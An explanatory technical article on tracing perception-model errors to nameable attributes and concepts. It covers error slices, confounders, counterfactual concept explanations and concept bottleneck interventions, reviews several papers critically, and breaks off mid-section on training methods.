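# Tracing the errors of vision models to concepts and attributes

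## What it means to trace a vision model's error to an attribute

Perception models are trained to turn images or other sensor data into labels, boxes or segment maps. Cars use them to find pedestrians, and hospitals use them to grade X-rays. A model can have high average accuracy while its errors are concentrated in particular kinds of image. The people who have to fix or certify it usually want a reason in ordinary words, such as that the pedestrian stood behind a parked van or that the X-ray was taken from an unusual angle. Tracing an error to an attribute means finding a property that a person can name and check, then testing whether it caused the error.

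A car's camera films a street at night, and the pedestrian detector draws no box around a woman standing at the kerb in a dark coat. An engineer who asks why the detector missed her can get three quite different answers.

One is a heat map (or saliency map), which colours each pixel by its importance for the model's output. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, described two limits of such maps. Each map covers one picture, so a person has to go through picture after picture to reach a conclusion about a whole class, and the user has no control over which concepts the map picks up. Suppose the map lights up on the coat. The colour may matter, or the cut, or the weak contrast with the hedge behind her, and the same bright patch fits all of these. Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, a survey,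 make a similar complaint: the maps reveal relevant regions but do not explain what happens inside the model. (Whether heat maps help people find faults anyway is a matter for experiments.)

Another answer is a training example, a picture that pushed the model towards its output. If the picture is mislabelled, the engineer can correct the label. If nothing is wrong with it, she still has to guess what it has in common with the woman at the kerb.

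The remaining answer is that the detector missed the pedestrian because she wore dark clothing, which is a named attribute. Unlike the other answers, this is a claim about pedestrians the engineer has not yet looked at. She can count the misses among dark-clothed pedestrians in a test set, or edit the coat in the image and run the detector again, and either result might show that the claim is false. If the claim passes these tests, she knows what data to collect. She could also blank out the bright patch or retrain without the suspect picture, but neither check would tell her which other pedestrians are at risk. *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues, 2025) calls named weaknesses "actionable" because developers can gather more images of the weak kind or give the existing ones more weight in training.

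The attribute blamed for an error also determines which repair makes sense. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (Abid, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a pathologist whose downloaded model does badly on his slides because their hues differ from those in the training data. He can recolour the slides without changing the model, whereas if the cause were different, he might have to retrain it.

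### The terms

An *attribute* is a property of an image or object that a person can name and check. Lee and colleagues' survey lists the usual kinds: properties of the scene ("sunny"), image qualities such as contrast, objects and their parts, and an object's material, texture or colour. A *concept* is an attribute as a model represents or predicts it internally. Many papers use "concept" for both, but the distinction matters for errors because a number inside a network that is supposed to stand for "dark coat" can fail to match the actual coat.

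An *annotated attribute* is a value that people assigned and that later users of the data treat as correct. A *learned attribute* is a value that a trained model predicted, either the model under test or a separate *attribute labeller*. Labellers are common because large image collections rarely come with the attributes a safety engineer cares about, and paying people to add them takes too much time and money. Gannamaneni and colleagues therefore use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to label attributes such as each pedestrian's age and clothing colour. A labeller also makes mistakes, which can lead engineers to trace an error to the wrong attribute.

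An *embedding* is the list of numbers that a layer inside a network produces for an image. A *concept activation vector* is a direction in the space of those numbers. To find one for "striped", Kim and colleagues collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, train a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their embeddings, and take the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary. Only the example pictures define the concept, which is convenient because any user can supply them, but is also a weakness.

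A *concept bottleneck model* first predicts named concepts and then predicts the label from those concepts alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, write it as $f(g(x))$, where the concept encoder $g$ turns the image $x$ into concept values and the label predictor $f$ turns those values into a label. They built one model that grades knee arthritis from 10 clinical concepts such as bone spurs, and another that identifies 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. A value in the bottleneck may not track the concept it is named after. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports concepts that do not correspond to anything meaningful in the image.

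A *spurious correlation* is a link between an attribute and a label that holds in the training data but not in general. Abid and colleagues created some on purpose. For instance, they trained a classifier on images in which dogs always appeared with snow, so that it would misclassify dogs without snow.

An *error slice* is a group of examples that share a describable property and on which the model errs unusually often. The shared property is essential because, as Gannamaneni and colleagues observe, anyone can build a group with a high error rate by collecting all the errors, and learn nothing from it. In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) treat finding the group and explaining its cause as separate problems, and criticize many earlier methods for solving only the first.

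### Three claims in one sentence

"The detector missed her because of her dark coat" can mean at least three things, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest is a claim of *association*: errors are more frequent where the attribute is present. A paper on medical images, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026), puts it in one line and calls any attribute that satisfies it an "error attribute":

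$$e(S_{y,\text{attr}}) \gg e(S_{y,\neg\text{attr}})$$

Here $e$ is the error rate, and the two groups contain examples of the same class $y$ with and without the attribute. Other definitions compare the group with the whole test set. In the standard definition, which *GH-ESD* (2025) describes, a group is an error slice if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a fixed threshold. *GH-ESD* then replaces this definition because a hard cut-off is sensitive to noise. Neither formula establishes that the attribute causes the errors.

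A paper can easily present an association as a cause. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compared the miss rates of several pedestrian detectors and found a mean gap of 21.1 percentage points when something hid the lower-body joints, against 4.7 points for the head. The paper says that occluding a joint "raises" the miss rate. That may well be right, but the typical case it gives is a pedestrian behind a low, wide obstacle such as a vehicle, and a parked vehicle also adds clutter and strong edges, which could contribute to the misses.

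A stronger, *counterfactual* claim is that changing the attribute, with all else equal, would correct the prediction. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) illustrates the difference with cars and bicycles. Because they often appear in the same photographs, many explanation methods will list "car" as a reason why a classifier recognised a bicycle, whether or not removing the car would alter the output.

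It matters where the engineer makes the change. She might edit the coat in the image. Abid and colleagues change the embedding instead. For a zebra that a classifier mistook for a wild dog, they look for the smallest realistic additions and removals of concepts, such as more stripes, that would restore the right label. In a concept bottleneck model, she can overwrite a concept value directly, which is called an *intervention*. Koh and colleagues caution that an intervention shows how the model's output depends on its own concept value, not how the world works. In their example, swelling may accompany arthritis without causing it. Correcting a wrong swelling value can still improve the predicted grade, although reducing the swelling in a real knee would not cure the arthritis.

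The third claim is about the stage at which the error arose. The model may have detected the attribute incorrectly, or detected it correctly and then predicted the wrong label. Suppose an arthritis model grades a knee too low. Its concept encoder may have given a low value for bone spurs where the radiologist can see one, or every concept value may have been right and the label predictor gave bone spurs too little weight. More X-rays with careful bone-spur labels would help in the first case but do very little in the second. Konforti and colleagues build their method on incorrectly detected concepts, and at one point write that systematic errors "must originate" there. That is too strong, since a label predictor can make errors even when every concept value is correct. Elsewhere in the paper they say "typically", which is safer.

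A counterfactual claim can be true even if we don't know at which stage the model went wrong. If a detector missed a woman in a dark coat but would have detected her in a lighter one, it might have failed to recognize the dark coat as clothing, or it might have recognized the coat but given a person in dark clothes too low a score.

### A worked example: dark clothing

An invented example shows how an attribute can be associated with errors without causing them. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 pedestrians. Of the 100 who wear dark clothes, 80 appear at night and 20 by day. Of the other 900, 100 appear at night and 800 by day. The detector misses 35% of pedestrians at night and 5% by day, whatever they are wearing.

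| | Missed at night | Missed by day | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark clothing | 28 of 80 (35%) | 1 of 20 (5%) | 29 of 100 (29%) |
| Other clothing | 35 of 100 (35%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 75 of 900 (8.3%) |
| All pedestrians | 63 of 180 (35%) | 41 of 820 (5%) | 104 of 1,000 (10.4%) |

An engineer who looks only at the right-hand column sees a miss rate of 29% for people in dark clothing and 8.3% for everyone else, a ratio of three and a half. Dark clothing easily qualifies as an error slice. Its miss rate is 18.6 points above the overall average and 2.8 times that average, while Gannamaneni and colleagues used a cut-off of 1.5 times in most of their experiments. The association is real and repeatable, but the counterfactual claim is false, because in this example a beige coat would not have prevented any of the 29 misses. Daylight would have prevented most of them, since about 30 of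 every 35 night-time misses would disappear if daylight never makes anyone harder to detect.

Time of day is a confounder here because it affects the errors and is unevenly spread between the groups. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) uses causal diagrams to show that a confounder can fully explain a performance gap between subgroups, even for the best possible predictor. The paper recommends controlling for it, for instance by reweighting the data. In the example, both clothing groups would be reweighted to match the whole test set, which is 18% night and 82% day. Both groups then have the same miss rate, 0.18 × 35% + 0.82 × 5% = 10.4%.

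A wrong diagnosis can also look right afterwards. Suppose the team orders 1,000 more pictures of people in dark clothes from the same streets. About 800 of them will be night scenes, so the detector may well improve, and the team will conclude that dark clothes were the problem. If the team had instead photographed its volunteers in dark clothes at noon, the detector probably would not have improved.

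Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023), in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, scored a segmentation model on 24,424 pedestrians in simulated street scenes. They used intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the area they cover together (1 is a perfect match). The simulator draws its pedestrians from a set of 3D figures, and figures 9 and 23 had the lowest scores. Figure 9 scored 0.16 to 0.18 below the four best figures. The researchers then paired pedestrians who were alike in distance, visibility, pixel count, box size and horizontal position. Figure 9's gap shrank to between −0.03 and 0.05, so most of it came from the situations in which the figure appeared. Figure 23's gap grew from between 0.18 and 0.20 to between 0.22 and 0.24, so the raw comparison had understated the problem. They therefore concluded that adding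 more images of figure 9 would be ineffective, while adding more of figure 23 might help.

This is good evidence that raw gaps can mislead in either direction, but it has limits. The researchers excluded pedestrians the model missed completely, so the result applies to poor outlines, not to cases like the woman at the kerb. Pairing on pixel count and box size could also remove too much. If figure 9 is a small person, errors caused by its size should still be attributed to the figure. Pairing can also only control for attributes that somebody recorded.

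### The order of work

An investigation therefore starts with choosing a list of attributes, because an error can't be traced to an attribute that isn't on the list. If the test set in the example had not included the time of day, dark clothing would have been the best explanation available. For road vehicles, the list can come from the *operational design domain*, the stated conditions in which an automated system is meant to work. It can also come from known difficulties of the task. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) sorts pedestrians into five categories, three for those hidden by the surroundings, by other people or by both, and two for those in the foreground or background.

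Explanations of single errors come next, because they take little effort and suggest what to look for. A search for groups then shows whether a suspected attribute accounts for many errors or just the one that somebody noticed. If the attribute values came from a labeller, people need to check a sample of them by eye at this stage, since a wrong label can create a group or hide one. The last step, before anyone pays for new training data, should be to test whether the attribute causes the errors by comparing otherwise similar images, editing images or intervening on concept values.

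## Explaining a single wrong prediction by changing its concepts

Unlike concept bottleneck models, most networks have no concept values that an engineer could overwrite. The engineer can instead move the image's embedding along concept activation vectors until the network predicts the right label, and note which concepts they had to add or remove. This gives a *counterfactual explanation*, a small change to an input or its representation that would have changed the prediction. Abid and colleagues automated this search in a method called conceptual counterfactual explanations. It takes less than 0.3 seconds per image on a single processor and requires access to the network's internal layers, but no training data or retraining.

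### From a list of concepts to an explanation

The method cuts the network at one layer. The lower part $b$ turns an image $x$ into an embedding $b(x)$, and the upper part $t$ turns the embedding into class scores. For natural photographs the researchers mostly used ResNet18, a common image classifier, and cut it just before the final layer.

They then drew up a list of 170 concepts, including objects (mirror), settings (street), textures (stripes) and image qualities (blurriness). They learned a concept activation vector for each one from 100 images that show the concept and 100 that do not. If $c_i$ is that vector, scaled to length 1, and $\phi_i$ is the offset of the linear classifier behind it, the signed distance of an image from the classifier's boundary is

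$$d_i(x) = c_i \cdot b(x) + \phi_i$$

and a positive distance means that the classifier judges the concept present. The researchers tested each classifier on held-out images and dropped concepts with an accuracy below 0.7, which left 168 of the 170. This is a fairly low bar, since guessing would score 0.5. A concept that only just passes has a classifier that gets three images in ten wrong, yet the search treats its direction as the concept itself.

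Some concepts take up more room in the embedding than others, so the method multiplies each direction by the largest distance $d_i^{\max}$ among the images used to learn it. One unit of "redness" is then the most redness in any of those images. With the scaled directions $\tilde{c}_i$, the search looks for weights $w_i$ that solve

$$\min_{w}\; \mathcal{L}_{CE}\Big(y,\; t\big(b(x) + \textstyle\sum_i w_i \tilde{c}_i\big)\Big) + \alpha \lVert w\rVert_1 + \beta \lVert w\rVert_2 \quad \text{with} \quad w_i^{\min} \le w_i \le w_i^{\max}$$

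The first term is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The first penalty grows with the total amount of change and tends to push most weights to exactly zero, so that the explanation contains few concepts. The second penalty is ten times weaker ($\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.01$) and discourages large weights. A positive weight means that more of the concept would have helped the model predict $y$, and a negative weight means that less of it would have.

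The limits on $w_i$ keep the changes realistic. If the concept classifier judges that the image already shows water, then $w^{\max} = 0$ for water and the search cannot add any. If the concept is absent, the upper limit is

$$w_i^{\max} = \frac{d_i^{\max} - d_i(x)}{d_i^{\max}}$$

so the altered embedding never contains more of the concept than the most extreme example image. Similar rules stop the search from removing a concept that is absent. (The paper's printed formula for the lower limit divides by the minimum distance, which is normally negative and would make the limit positive. Dividing by $d_i^{\max}$ gives the limit that the text describes.) The search takes a step downhill, moves any weight outside its limits back to the nearest one, and repeats.

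To show why the limits matter, the researchers trained a model on 50 images of dogs with water and 50 of dogs with a bed. A simpler version of the method, which tries one concept at a time without limits, recommended adding water to an image that already had it. With the limits, the score for water dropped. These examples don't measure how often the problem occurs. The limits can also rule out the right answer. In the paper's zebra example, the stripes were faint, but if the stripes classifier classifies them as present, the search cannot add more. A setting relaxes this rule, but the researchers used the strict default unless they stated otherwise.

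### A toy case

Suppose an embedding contains only two values, one for stripes and one for grass. The zebra score is 2 × stripes + grass, and the dog score is always 1.5. In a zebra photograph with stripes at 0.3 and grass at 0.4, the concept classifiers label both concepts absent. The zebra score is 1.0, so the model predicts "dog".

The gap is 0.5. Adding 0.25 of stripes would close it, as would adding 0.5 of grass, or 0.2 of stripes and 0.1 of grass (0.3 in total). The first penalty depends on the total added, so the smallest correction is stripes alone, and the explanation is that the zebra had too little stripe.

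If we remove stripes from the concept list, the search returns 0.5 of grass. The new explanation corrects the label, stays within the limits and uses only one concept, so it passes every check in the method. It is also true of this model, because more grass would have changed the prediction. But an engineer who acted on it would look for photographs of zebras in meadows. The only sign that a concept is missing is that the correction is twice as large as before, and she would not know that unless she had seen the smaller one.

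The real search continues past the decision boundary because the cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the zebra score rises further above the other classes' scores. It stops when adding more of a concept would increase the penalties by more than it reduces the loss, or when it reaches a limit. The weights are therefore better for ranking concepts than for measuring the smallest change that would correct the prediction.

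### Planted faults

To find out whether such explanations are right, one needs errors with a known cause. Abid and colleagues created them by training 20 models to tell apart cats, dogs, bears, birds and elephants, with 750 images each. In each model's training set, one class always appeared with the same companion, such as dogs with snow, cats with keyboards or elephants with buildings. For each model they then took 50 images of that class without the companion that the model got wrong, and checked whether the companion was among the three top-ranked concepts. The results, from 2022, were as follows:

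| Method | Planted concept in the top three | Median rank (averaged over models) |
|---|---|---|
| Full search | 95% | 1.85 |
| One concept at a time, no limits | 91% | 2.00 |
| CoCoX | 73% | 4.63 |
| Full search on a control model without the planted fault | 4% | 32.3 |
| Random choice | 2% | 82.65 |

CoCoX is an earlier counterfactual method by Akula and colleagues (2020). Its public code did not contain the algorithm, so the researchers wrote their own version and changed parts of it. The 73% might therefore understate how well the original works.

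The full search beats random choice by too much for the difference to be due to chance, but three features of the test make 95% look better than it is.

The researchers retrained only the final layer of a ResNet18 that had already learned from ImageNet, a large photo collection. All 20 faults therefore lie in that layer, above the cut, and the embeddings below it are the same in every model. This is about the easiest place for the method to find a fault. A network whose lower layers fail to detect a dark coat would be a harder test.

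The control figure is also an average of very uneven results. It is zero for 17 of the 20 scenarios, but in the other three the search on the control model identified water for 66% of the bird images, horses for 50% of the dog images and cabinets for 18% of the cat images, although nobody had planted those links there. (These per-scenario figures average to about 7%, not the 4% in the paper's summary.) Perhaps the network had already learned from ImageNet to associate birds with water, or perhaps the "water" direction overlaps with features of birds. Either way, the 96% hit rate for water in the model with the planted fault is weak evidence that the search detected that fault.

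The third problem is that the test counts the missing companion as the correct explanation for every mistake. The paper also reports each model's accuracy on 50 images with the companion and 50 without, and the averages are 82% and 50%. If the two sets are otherwise equally hard, more than a third of the mistakes would have happened even with the companion in the picture. For elephants, accuracy was 82% with a building and 72% without, so nearly two thirds of the mistakes would have remained, yet the search named buildings for all 50 images. The search was right that this model relies on buildings, but that does not show that a building would have corrected each prediction, because the search can add far more "building" to an embedding than a real building might.

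Two further experiments support the method. When only some of a class's training images contained the companion, the search still identified it in most of the 20 scenarios, provided the share was at least about 20%. This is closer to real data, where links are rarely perfect. The researchers also took photographs of Granny Smith apples, which were always in colour in the training data, and gradually turned them grey. As the model's confidence in the right label fell, the weight on "greenness" rose, and the pattern held over 25 apples. Because the researchers had made the change themselves, they knew it had caused the drop in confidence.

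The top-ranked concept alone is less reliable than the top three. In the snow scenario, "muzzle" and "dog" sometimes took the top two places. An engineer learns nothing about the error from an explanation that a missed dog needed more of the concept "dog".

### When the right concept is not on the list

The toy case lost its explanation when stripes left the list. Abid and colleagues did the same to their 20 models by deleting the planted concept and running the search again. Some of the top-five lists, averaged over 50 mistakes each, were:

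| Class and deleted companion | Top five concepts without it |
|---|---|
| Dog, bed | Sofa, dog, bedclothes, muzzle, headboard |
| Cat, keyboard | Cat, computer, inside arm, paper, faucet |
| Dog, snow | Mountain, car, dog, minibike, headlight |
| Elephant, building | Horse, cow, pedestal, car, bucket |
| Bear, chair | Food, candlestick, plate, lamp, fabric |

The paper concludes that almost all the lists contain a hint about the deleted concept. That seems fair for beds and keyboards, but for snow, "mountain" is a hint mainly to a reader who already knows the answer. Three of the five concepts listed for snow relate to vehicles, so an engineer who did not know about the snow could reasonably waste time collecting pictures of dogs next to cars.

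The search always returns the best combination of the concepts on its list, even when none of them fits. When the researchers applied it to skin photographs, it sometimes returned "water" or "ashcan", probably because the directions for those concepts resemble skin textures that were not on the list. They suggest that users discard such answers. Users can see that "ashcan" is wrong for a skin photograph, but they would miss a wrong concept that sounds plausible.

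*ELUDE* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) estimates how much of a classifier's behaviour a list of attributes leaves out. It fits a sparse linear model that uses only the annotated attributes of images to reproduce the classifier's outputs, whether right or wrong. The share of outputs it reproduces is the part of the classifier's behaviour that the list accounts for. For a classifier that separates indoor from outdoor scenes, six attributes from a pool of 112 (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of outputs. For a classifier with 16 scene categories, the same pool reproduced only 46.2%. That figure should be compared with the 78.0% that a linear model achieved on the same images using the network's own features.

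The shortfall varied widely by category. The attributes reproduced 99% of the "home or hotel" predictions but none of the predictions in seven other categories, including indoor sports. When Ramaswamy and colleagues added eight unnamed features from the network, the 16-category figure rose to over 75%. People can look at the images that score highest on each feature, try to name it ("castle-like buildings" was one such name), and add the new attribute to the list.

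Even a concept bottleneck model can have this problem. The annotated attributes reproduced 29.4% of the outputs of Koh and colleagues' bird classifier, only slightly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary network trained on the same birds.

These percentages cover all predictions. Since most predictions of a good classifier are correct, a list could reproduce 95% of them and still miss nearly every error. To explain errors, an engineer should compute the percentage separately for the images the model got wrong.

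A language model can also write the list of concepts. *DECIDER* (Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues, 2024) asks GPT-3 for visual attributes of each class and trains a second classifier whose features align with those attributes in CLIP's embedding space. Disagreement between the two classifiers signals a likely error. To explain the error, the method adjusts the weight of each attribute in the second classifier until the two classifiers' probabilities match. If the weight of "thin whiskers" has to fall before the second classifier also mistakes a cat for a dog, the researchers infer that the first one gave too little weight to whiskers.

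The inference is weak because it shows one way to make the second classifier go wrong, and the first may have gone wrong in another way. The list is also incomplete by design. The prompt is for attributes that describe the class, so a list for water birds should contain beaks and feathers but not the land behind the bird, which is the spurious cue in one of the paper's own test sets. The paper gives only examples of its explanations and doesn't test them on planted faults. Subramanyam and colleagues did test how an incomplete list affects error detection. On the water-bird data, removing five attributes per class reduced the share of errors they caught from 60% to 49%, about the same as the 48% caught using the original classifier's own uncertainty.

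### Smallest sets of concepts

Suppose a model labels a picture "car" whenever the evidence for a car adds up to at least 2. A photograph of a truck contains three concepts, "van", "taxi" and "road", each worth 1. The total is 3, so the model wrongly answers "car". Erasing any one concept still leaves a total of 2, so the answer doesn't change. An engineer who erases only one concept at a time might conclude that none of the three matters, but erasing any two would change the answer.

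*Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for sets of concepts. An *abductive* explanation is a minimal set that is enough to keep the prediction, whichever other concepts are erased. A *contrastive* explanation is a minimal set whose erasure changes the prediction when all other concepts are kept. Minimal means that no concept can be left out of the set, so one image can have many such sets of different sizes. In the truck example, every pair of concepts is both an abductive and a contrastive explanation.

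To write this down, let $z$ be the embedding, $h$ the final part of the network and $k$ its prediction. A list of zeros and ones, $b$, states which concepts to erase ($b_j = 0$) and which to keep ($b_j = 1$). A set $X$ is sufficient to keep the prediction if

$$\forall b:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \in X} b_j = 1\Big) \rightarrow h(\text{erase}(z, b)) = k$$

and sufficient to change it if

$$\exists b:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{j \notin X} b_j = 1\Big) \wedge h(\text{erase}(z, b)) \neq k$$

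An explanation is a set that meets one of these conditions and has no smaller subset that also meets it.

Checking the first condition directly is infeasible because, with 300 concepts and ten of them in $X$, there are $2^{290}$ ways to keep or erase the rest. The researchers avoid this by assuming *monotonicity*, which means that if the model gives its original prediction with some concepts erased, restoring one of them will not change that prediction. A single run of the network with every concept outside $X$ erased is then enough, because if the prediction stays the same, it will also stay the same when fewer of those concepts are erased.

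The assumption is least plausible for wrong predictions, because the image usually still contains features of the true object, and these count against the wrong label. If the truck has a visible cargo bed, which counts −1 towards "car", the total is now 2 and the model still answers "car". The quick check keeps "van" and "taxi", erases the rest and gets a total of 2, so it classifies the pair as sufficient. But restoring the cargo bed lowers the total to 1, which shows that the pair was not sufficient.

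Canizales and colleagues tested the assumption by taking sets that had passed the quick check and restoring up to ten random concepts. For groups of correctly classified images, the prediction stayed the same in 71% to 99% of the tests. Only three groups of misclassified images had enough data, and their rates were 99% for lakes labelled as pasture, 65% for trucks and 53% for rivers labelled as crops. They say that the property holds for the "great majority" of cases, which is hard to reconcile with the 53% for rivers.

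The quick check is more reliable for contrastive sets. The researchers prove that for a smallest set, it always agrees with the full definition, even without monotonicity, because if erasing only part of the set changed the prediction, that part would be a smaller contrastive set. The proof doesn't cover every search procedure, though. One of their procedures starts from a large set and drops concepts one at a time, and it can stop too early when monotonicity doesn't hold.

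This method defines concepts with words instead of example pictures. The researchers put each word into captions such as "a photo of a …", average CLIP's embeddings of the captions, and use linear maps to translate between CLIP's embeddings and those of the classifier. Building a list of 150 to 300 concepts this way takes little work. They also compare several ways to erase a concept. Ortho makes the smallest change to the embedding that sets the concept's score to zero and leaves the other concepts' scores unchanged. LEACE transforms the embeddings so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

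The table shows the most common contrastive explanations for four kinds of error, with the share of images to which each applies:

| Error | Concepts erased with Ortho | Concepts erased with LEACE |
|---|---|---|
| Truck given another label | Taxi (55%), whip (48%) | Civic (75%), taxi (70%), van (65%) |
| Deer labelled car | Wild, lion, pasture, extinct (80% each) | Traffic, parking, van, bus (100% each) |
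| River labelled annual crop | Villa (38%) | Solar and fast (80%), villa and fast (78%) |
| Lake labelled pasture | Sea (100%), ocean (99%), fog (98%) | Smoke, comet, dust, ocean, sea (100% each) |

A model could plausibly misclassify a truck because it resembles a van or a taxi, or mistake a deer beside a road for a car because of the traffic. But the explanation for the deer is entirely different under the other erasure method, where removing "wild" or "lion" changes the answer. The definitions give an engineer no basis for deciding which column to trust. The deer group's shares are also all multiples of a fifth, which suggests it contains only about five photographs.

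A more basic problem is that a contrastive set only has to change the prediction. The paper presents the sets for misclassified images as repairs, but with ten classes the new label may also be wrong. Too much "sea" is an odd reason for a model to label a lake as pasture, and erasing that concept may well have moved the lake to another wrong label. The search by Abid and colleagues, by contrast, aims for the correct label. Anyone who uses contrastive sets on errors should record the new label and discard the sets that lead to another mistake.

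Erasing every concept at once checks whether the list is incomplete. If the prediction stays the same, it depends on something that the list does not cover. For CLIP used as a classifier, erasing 150 concepts was enough to change at least three quarters of the predictions under every erasure method. Canizales and colleagues left out the images that failed the check, so the shares in the table describe only images that the list could explain. The check is also fairly easy to pass. CLIP's embeddings have 512 dimensions, and setting the scores of 300 words to zero can remove 300 of them, which would probably change most predictions even if the right concept was not among the words.

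The researchers also checked some explanations against real pictures. They used an image generator to paint over the concepts in a contrastive set, such as the sea and the freight around a ship, in correctly classified images. Erasing those concepts from the embedding had changed the prediction, but painting them out of the picture left 96% of the predictions the same, and the embeddings still scored positive for the missing concepts. The researchers interpret this as the network inferring the sea from the ship. The direction for "sea" may also represent more than water. So erasing "dark clothing" from the embedding could make the detector find the woman at the kerb even if a pale coat would not have.

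## Telling a misread concept from a wrong conclusion

If people have annotated the concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts, an auditor can tell which of its two stages caused an error. She compares the model's concept values with the annotated ones, then substitutes the annotated values and checks whether the predicted label changes.

### Replacing concept values

The auditor first gives the label predictor all the annotated concept values at once. If the label becomes correct, the error came from the concept encoder. If the label stays wrong, better concept values would not have helped. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) gives two possible reasons for this: the concepts are insufficient to determine the label, or the label predictor relies on, for example, a spurious correlation. To check whether the concepts are insufficient, the auditor can look for two images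 with identical annotated concepts but different labels, since no label predictor could get both right. A rare combination of concepts can also cause such errors, as Konforti and colleagues found in some of their error slices.

If the encoder is at fault, the auditor replaces one concept at a time. Suppose a model assigns the label "A" when $2a + 2b + c - 3$ is above 0. For one image, the true concepts $(a, b, c)$ are (1, 1, 0), but the encoder predicts (1, 0.1, 0.6).

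| Values given to the label predictor | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All annotated: (1, 1, 0) | 1.0 | A |
| All predicted: (1, 0.1, 0.6) | −0.2 | Not A |
| Only $b$ replaced: (1, 1, 0.6) | 1.6 | A |
| Only $c$ replaced: (1, 0.1, 0) | −0.8 | Not A |

The encoder misread both $b$ and $c$, but only the mistake about $b$ caused the wrong label. The mistake about $c$ raised the score, so correcting it alone would move the image further from "A". An auditor who only listed the misread concepts would blame both, and the team might collect new training images for $c$ that would not fix this error.

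Rounding the predicted values before checking them can hide the fault. If the encoder had predicted (0.7, 0.7, 0), every value would round correctly, but the score would still be −0.2. The label predictor is fine here, because it gives the right label from the annotated values. The encoder's confidence in $a$ and $b$ was too low, and raising either value to 1 corrects the label.

Replacing a model's concept values with the true ones can also make a correct prediction wrong, if the prediction was right only because two misreadings cancelled out. *Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) measured both effects on bird photographs by raising the value of every concept that the annotations listed as present. This corrected 60.67% of the errors but changed 9.92% of the predictions that had been right. Overall, accuracy rose from 76.46% to 83.16%. An auditor should therefore run the same replacements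 on images the model classified correctly, to measure how often they change the prediction.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) treats image editing as a separate kind of intervention. It cannot replace this test, because an edited image passes through both stages again, so a changed label would not show which stage caused the error.

### When several concepts are wrong

Suppose the encoder had done worse and predicted (0.2, 0.2, 0.9) for the same image. The score is now −1.3, and the result depends on the order in which the auditor replaces the values:

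| Order of replacement | Score after each step | Replacement that first gives "A" |
|---|---|---|
| $a$, $b$, $c$ | 0.3, 1.9, 1.0 | $a$ |
| $b$, $a$, $c$ | 0.3, 1.9, 1.0 | $b$ |
| $c$, $a$, $b$ | −2.2, −0.6, 1.0 | $b$ |
| $a$, $c$, $b$ | 0.3, −0.6, 1.0 | $a$, but $c$ then undoes it |

An auditor who stops at the first correct label will blame $a$ or $b$ depending on where she starts. The last row is worse because the label becomes correct and then wrong again, even though every replacement is true. Correcting $a$ was enough only while the encoder's mistake about $c$ remained.

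The safest remedy is to try correcting every combination of the misread concepts and report the smallest combinations that fix the label. This often takes little compute, because the auditor only has to rerun the small label predictor. Koh and colleagues report that their independently trained bird model got 3.4% of its 112 concepts wrong, or about four per image, which gives 16 combinations. Misclassified images probably have more misread concepts, but even ten give 1,024 combinations. Trying combinations matters most if the label predictor responds to concepts jointly. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a wrong prediction, in a test on restaurant reviews, that only a method based on concept interactions could correct, with a single replacement. This is one example, and it comes from a text model rather than a vision model.

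Most research on the order of replacements aims instead to improve predictions while asking a human expert as few questions as possible. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shin, Jo and colleagues, 2023) compares six ways to choose the next concept. On the bird data, replacing concepts in random order took 43 replacements to halve the model's error, while starting with the values closest to 0.5, where the encoder was least certain, took only 12.

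That order would work poorly in the first example. The value of $c$ was 0.6, so the auditor would replace it first and make the score worse, and she would correct the confident mistake about $b$ only later. Shin and colleagues also tried starting with the largest gap between predicted and true values, but only for comparison, because nobody knows the true values when a model is in use. An auditor with annotations does know them, and with this order she would replace $b$ first. But the order doesn't account for how much weight the label predictor gives each concept, so she may as well compute the change in score directly.

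An auditor has to change related concepts together. A bird model may have separate values for "red wing" and "black wing", and raising one without lowering the other produces a combination absent from the label predictor's training data. Koh and colleagues therefore replaced all the wing colours in one step, and did the same for other groups of attributes.

### How training affects the test

The test assumes that the label predictor works properly on annotated values. That depends on how the developers trained it, and Koh and colleagues compared three training methods.

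In *independent* training, the concept encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts, and the label predictor separately learns to predict the label from the annotated concepts. Because the label predictor was trained on annotated values, any wrong label it gives for them comes from a fault in the predictor or in the concept list.

In *sequential* training, the encoder trains first, and the label predictor then trains on the encoder's predictions and can adapt to their patterns. If the encoder rarely gives bone spurs more than 0.6, the label predictor may learn to treat 0.6 as a clear case, and an annotated value of 1 is then unlike the values it was trained on. A wrong label after replacement could therefore come from a faulty label predictor or just from an unfamiliar input.

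In *joint* training, both stages learn together by minimizing

$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x_i)),\, y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g(x_i),\, c_i\big) \Big]$$

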